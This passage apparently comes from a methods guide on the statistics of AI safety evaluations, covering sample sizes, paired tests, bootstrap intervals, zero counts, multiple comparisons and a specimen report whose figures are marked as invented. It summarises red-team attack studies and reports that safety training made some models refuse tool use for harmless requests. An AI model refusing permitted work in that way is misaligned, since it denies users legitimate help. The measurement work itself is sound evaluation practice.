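The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The evaluator has to supply the two harm rates, using the pilot for p0 and the smallest worthwhile improvement for p1. For the constructed example, the results are:

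| Category | p0 | p1 | Responses per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 4% | 1% | about 420 |
| B: hate | 20% | 10% | 196 |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 80% | 60% | 79 |

Category A needs the most responses, even though the intervention prevents the largest share of harm there, because the harm rate falls by only three percentage points. The required sample size rises quickly as harm becomes rarer. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per condition, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. An evaluation using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect such a fall less than a quarter of the time.

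Showing that an effect differs between two categories usually takes more data than showing an effect within one, because the comparison combines the chance errors in four harm rates instead of two. If the two effects are estimated with equal precision, the difference between them has twice the variance of either one. Detecting a difference as large as one category's own effect then takes twice as many responses per condition in each category, and detecting a difference half that size takes eight times as many.

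The number of responses needed also depends on the measure. Detecting the difference between categories A and B would take about 480 responses per condition in each category if the effect is measured as a probability difference, 2,200 if it is measured as a relative reduction and 3,100 if it is measured as an odds ratio. The constructed test had 1,000 per category, which was too few to settle whether the odds ratio is the same in A and B.

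Regressions with prompt effects have no simple sample-size formula, but evaluators can use simulation to choose a sample size. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared attacks by people and by a language model, and tested whether the difference depended on whether the original statement was true. The researchers used estimates from a pilot to simulate 1,000 datasets at each sample size. This interaction was significant in 93% of the datasets with 456 attack sequences and 97% of those with 608. They also simulated data with no interaction to check that the test gave false positives only about 5% of the time.

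### Pairing the prompts

Sending the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces the number needed, because a prompt that is easy or hard for the model tends to be so in both. If each prompt gets one attempt per condition, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − ΔP²) / ΔP²

Here d is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction, known as discordant pairs. In category B, 130 prompts stopped producing harm and 30 started, so d is 16%, and the evaluator needs about 118 prompts instead of 196. If 100 prompts had stopped producing harm and none had started, d would be 10% and 71 prompts would be enough.

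The two harm rates alone don't determine d, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a pilot. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired comparison of language models with and without a safety layer, but had no pilot data. The researchers calculated that they needed 197 conversations per model to detect a change about as large as a fall from 50% to 40%. That is enough if the outcomes in the two conditions have a correlation of about 0.5. With no correlation, they would need nearly twice as many.

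Pairing also makes the estimates more precise. In category B, the standard error of ΔP is 1.2 percentage points with pairing and 1.6 without it. For the relative reduction, the evaluator can calculate an interval from the logarithm of the ratio of harm rates, whose standard error is

√(discordant pairs / (harmful without × harmful with)) = √(160 / (200 × 100)) = 0.089

The ratio in category B is 0.5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.089 on the log scale gives a range from 0.42 to 0.60, or a reduction of 40% to 58%.

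After comparing many methods by simulation, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference in small tests. It adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of prompts, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when few labels change. For a single harm rate, he recommends the Wilson interval, which Li et al. and Zhang et al. also use because it still works near 0% and 100%.

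### Repeated attempts and related prompts

Ten attempts at one prompt provide less information than one attempt at each of ten prompts. The usual correction divides the number of responses by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 responses per condition and ρ is 0.5. Twenty attempts at each of 50 prompts have a design effect of 10.5, so they estimate the category's harm rate about as precisely as 95 independent responses would. One attempt at each of 1,000 prompts would give the full 1,000. Repeated attempts are still necessary to find out which prompts have become more dangerous.

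Prompts written from the same template also give correlated results. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of its apparent size.

McNemar's test needs one label per prompt in each condition, so it doesn't directly apply to repeated attempts. Evaluators can use a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts instead:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
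2. For each prompt drawn, include all its responses from both conditions.
3. Calculate p0, p1, the difference and the relative reduction from this new set.
4. Repeat the process a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Because each prompt's responses stay together, the interval reflects their similarity without the evaluator having to estimate ρ.

Nawal and colleagues used this method with 2,000 draws. In one experiment, they wrote eight versions of each of 147 harmful requests, which gave 1,176 records per model. They resampled the 147 requests, which they call behaviors, and kept all eight versions of each together. Treating the 1,176 records as independent could have made the intervals too narrow.

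They used the same approach to test the effect of removing one component of a model's internal state. For each behavior, they compared how often the model called the web tool with that component removed and with a random one removed, and took the difference before resampling. Removing the chosen component made one model, Hermes-3, call the tool 7.0 percentage points more often than removing the random one did (95% interval 4.6 to 9.5).

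The bootstrap is less reliable with few prompts. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no data were too narrow even with 100 items, and he advises against them for smaller tests. Nawal and colleagues had enough behaviors to avoid most of this problem.

### When a count is zero

Even if an evaluator finds no harm in 100 responses, the true harm rate could be about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57%.

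When the observed rate p is 0, the simplest formula for a confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty.

If a test records no harmful outputs with the intervention, the relative reduction is 100%, however small the test. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from seven in 70 to none. An intervention with only a 65% chance of stopping each of those seven attacks would still stop all of them one time in 20.

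Odds ratios and logarithms need counts above zero, so analysts often add a small constant to every cell of the table. That constant can determine the result. Suppose harmful replies fall from three in 100 to none:

| Constant added to each cell | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

The data are the same in every row, but the estimated effect varies by a factor of nearly eight. The constant can even create an apparent effect when the two conditions have different numbers of responses. If an evaluator finds no harm in 1,000 responses without the intervention and none in 100 with it, adding 0.5 to each cell gives an odds ratio of about 10, as if the intervention had increased the odds of harm tenfold.

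The evaluator should report the raw counts and an interval for the difference between the two conditions. If there were harmful outputs at baseline but none with the intervention, the report can give the relative reduction as 100% with a lower limit. If there were none in either condition, the report should mark the relative reduction as not measured.

### Testing many categories

If an intervention does nothing and an evaluator tests it in 20 separate categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared every pair of ten models, which made 45 tests, so it required a p-value below 0.0011.

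Holm's version of the correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a result is not significant. With either method, 11 of Li and colleagues' 13 significant results would remain significant. The fall from seven successful attacks to none would no longer be significant, because its p-value is 0.016.

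Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of responses needed. Category B requires 196 responses per condition for a single test. With a Bonferroni correction, it requires about 260 if it is one of three categories and about 370 if it is one of 20. When evaluators test several safeguards on the same prompts, the results are correlated, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Arawjo then recommends the Romano–Wolf method if there are at least 30 items, because it accounts for the correlation.

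An evaluator who claims that the intervention works in at least one category should correct for multiple comparisons, because each extra category adds another chance of a false positive. No correction is needed if the intervention must pass in every category to be approved, since extra categories then make approval harder. But this rule can reject an intervention that works. With 80% power in each of three categories and independent tests, an intervention that works in all three has only a 51% chance of passing every test.

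Correction can also hide a category where harm has risen, because a stricter threshold makes a real increase easier to miss. It is safer to use new prompts to retest any category that shows a suspicious rise.

### Harmless prompts

Every test of a safeguard needs a parallel test on harmless requests, with its own baseline and sample size. Singh and Srinivasa tested a restrictive sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a coding agent can use. None of the 36 attacks caused harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 legitimate tasks. All 12 failed tasks needed the network.

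Safety training can make a model stop using a tool for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Nawal and colleagues trained seven models to write refusals to harmful requests, three used the web tool less for harmful requests and still used it for at least 94.9% of harmless ones. Two others stopped using it for harmless requests altogether. Those two would have looked like successes if the evaluation had counted only harmful tool calls.

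The harmless requests should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, because a filter is most likely to confuse requests that look alike. The test also has to be large enough to detect a meaningful drop in success on harmless requests. Li and colleagues used 30 harmless tasks for each combination of model and area. Across all 15 combinations, the average success rate fell from 83.1% to 79.8%, but they found the change within each combination too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 3.3-point fall with separate samples would take about 2,200 tasks per condition.

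Failing to find a significant increase in refusals doesn't show there was none. To support a claim of no meaningful increase, the evaluator should choose the largest acceptable increase beforehand and run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out anything larger. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), a study of whether a method for speeding up language models affects their safety, used a margin of three percentage points in either direction.

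### A specimen report

Readers need counts as well as percentages. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. Both counts also have to use the same unit, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of responses, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

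Here is a report for the constructed example. The paired results for A and C, the judge's accuracy and the refusal figures are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to turn on the intervention in the live service |
| Estimand | Change in the share of harmful replies over the live mix, with one attempt per prompt |
| Conditions | Same model, system prompt and settings, with and without the intervention |
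| Prompts | 1,000 per category, fixed before the test, each sent once in each condition |
| Live weights | A 90%, B 9%, C 1%, from a sample of the service's traffic |
| Judge | Trained reviewers who did not know which condition a response came from |
| Judge accuracy | Against expert labels, reviewers caught 291 of 300 harmful responses and wrongly flagged none of 600 harmless ones, with similar results in both conditions |
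| Tests | Exact McNemar test in each category, with a threshold of 0.0167 to allow for three tests |

The harm results are as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Category | Harmful without | Harmful with | Prompts that stopped / began producing harm | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 33 / 3 | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.8) | 75% (55% to 86%) |
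| B: hate | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 130 / 30 | −10.0 (−12.4 to −7.6) | 50% (40% to 58%) |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 260 / 60 | −20.0 (−23.2 to −16.7) | 25% (21% to 29%) |
| Live mix | 6.2% | 2.4% | | −3.8 (−4.9 to −2.7) | 61% (50% to 70%) |

The reductions are significant in all three categories, and the intervention prevents about 38 harmful replies per 1,000 prompts in the live mix. On 3,000 harmless prompts about similar subjects, refusals rose from 60 (2%) to 150 (5%), an increase of 3.0 points (2.3 to 3.7), or about 30 per 1,000 prompts.

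The intervals don't account for the judge's errors. Reviewers wrongly flagged none of 600 harmless responses, but by the rule of three their false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, about five of the ten responses flagged as harmful in category A with the intervention would be false alarms, and the relative reduction there would be about 86% instead of 75%.
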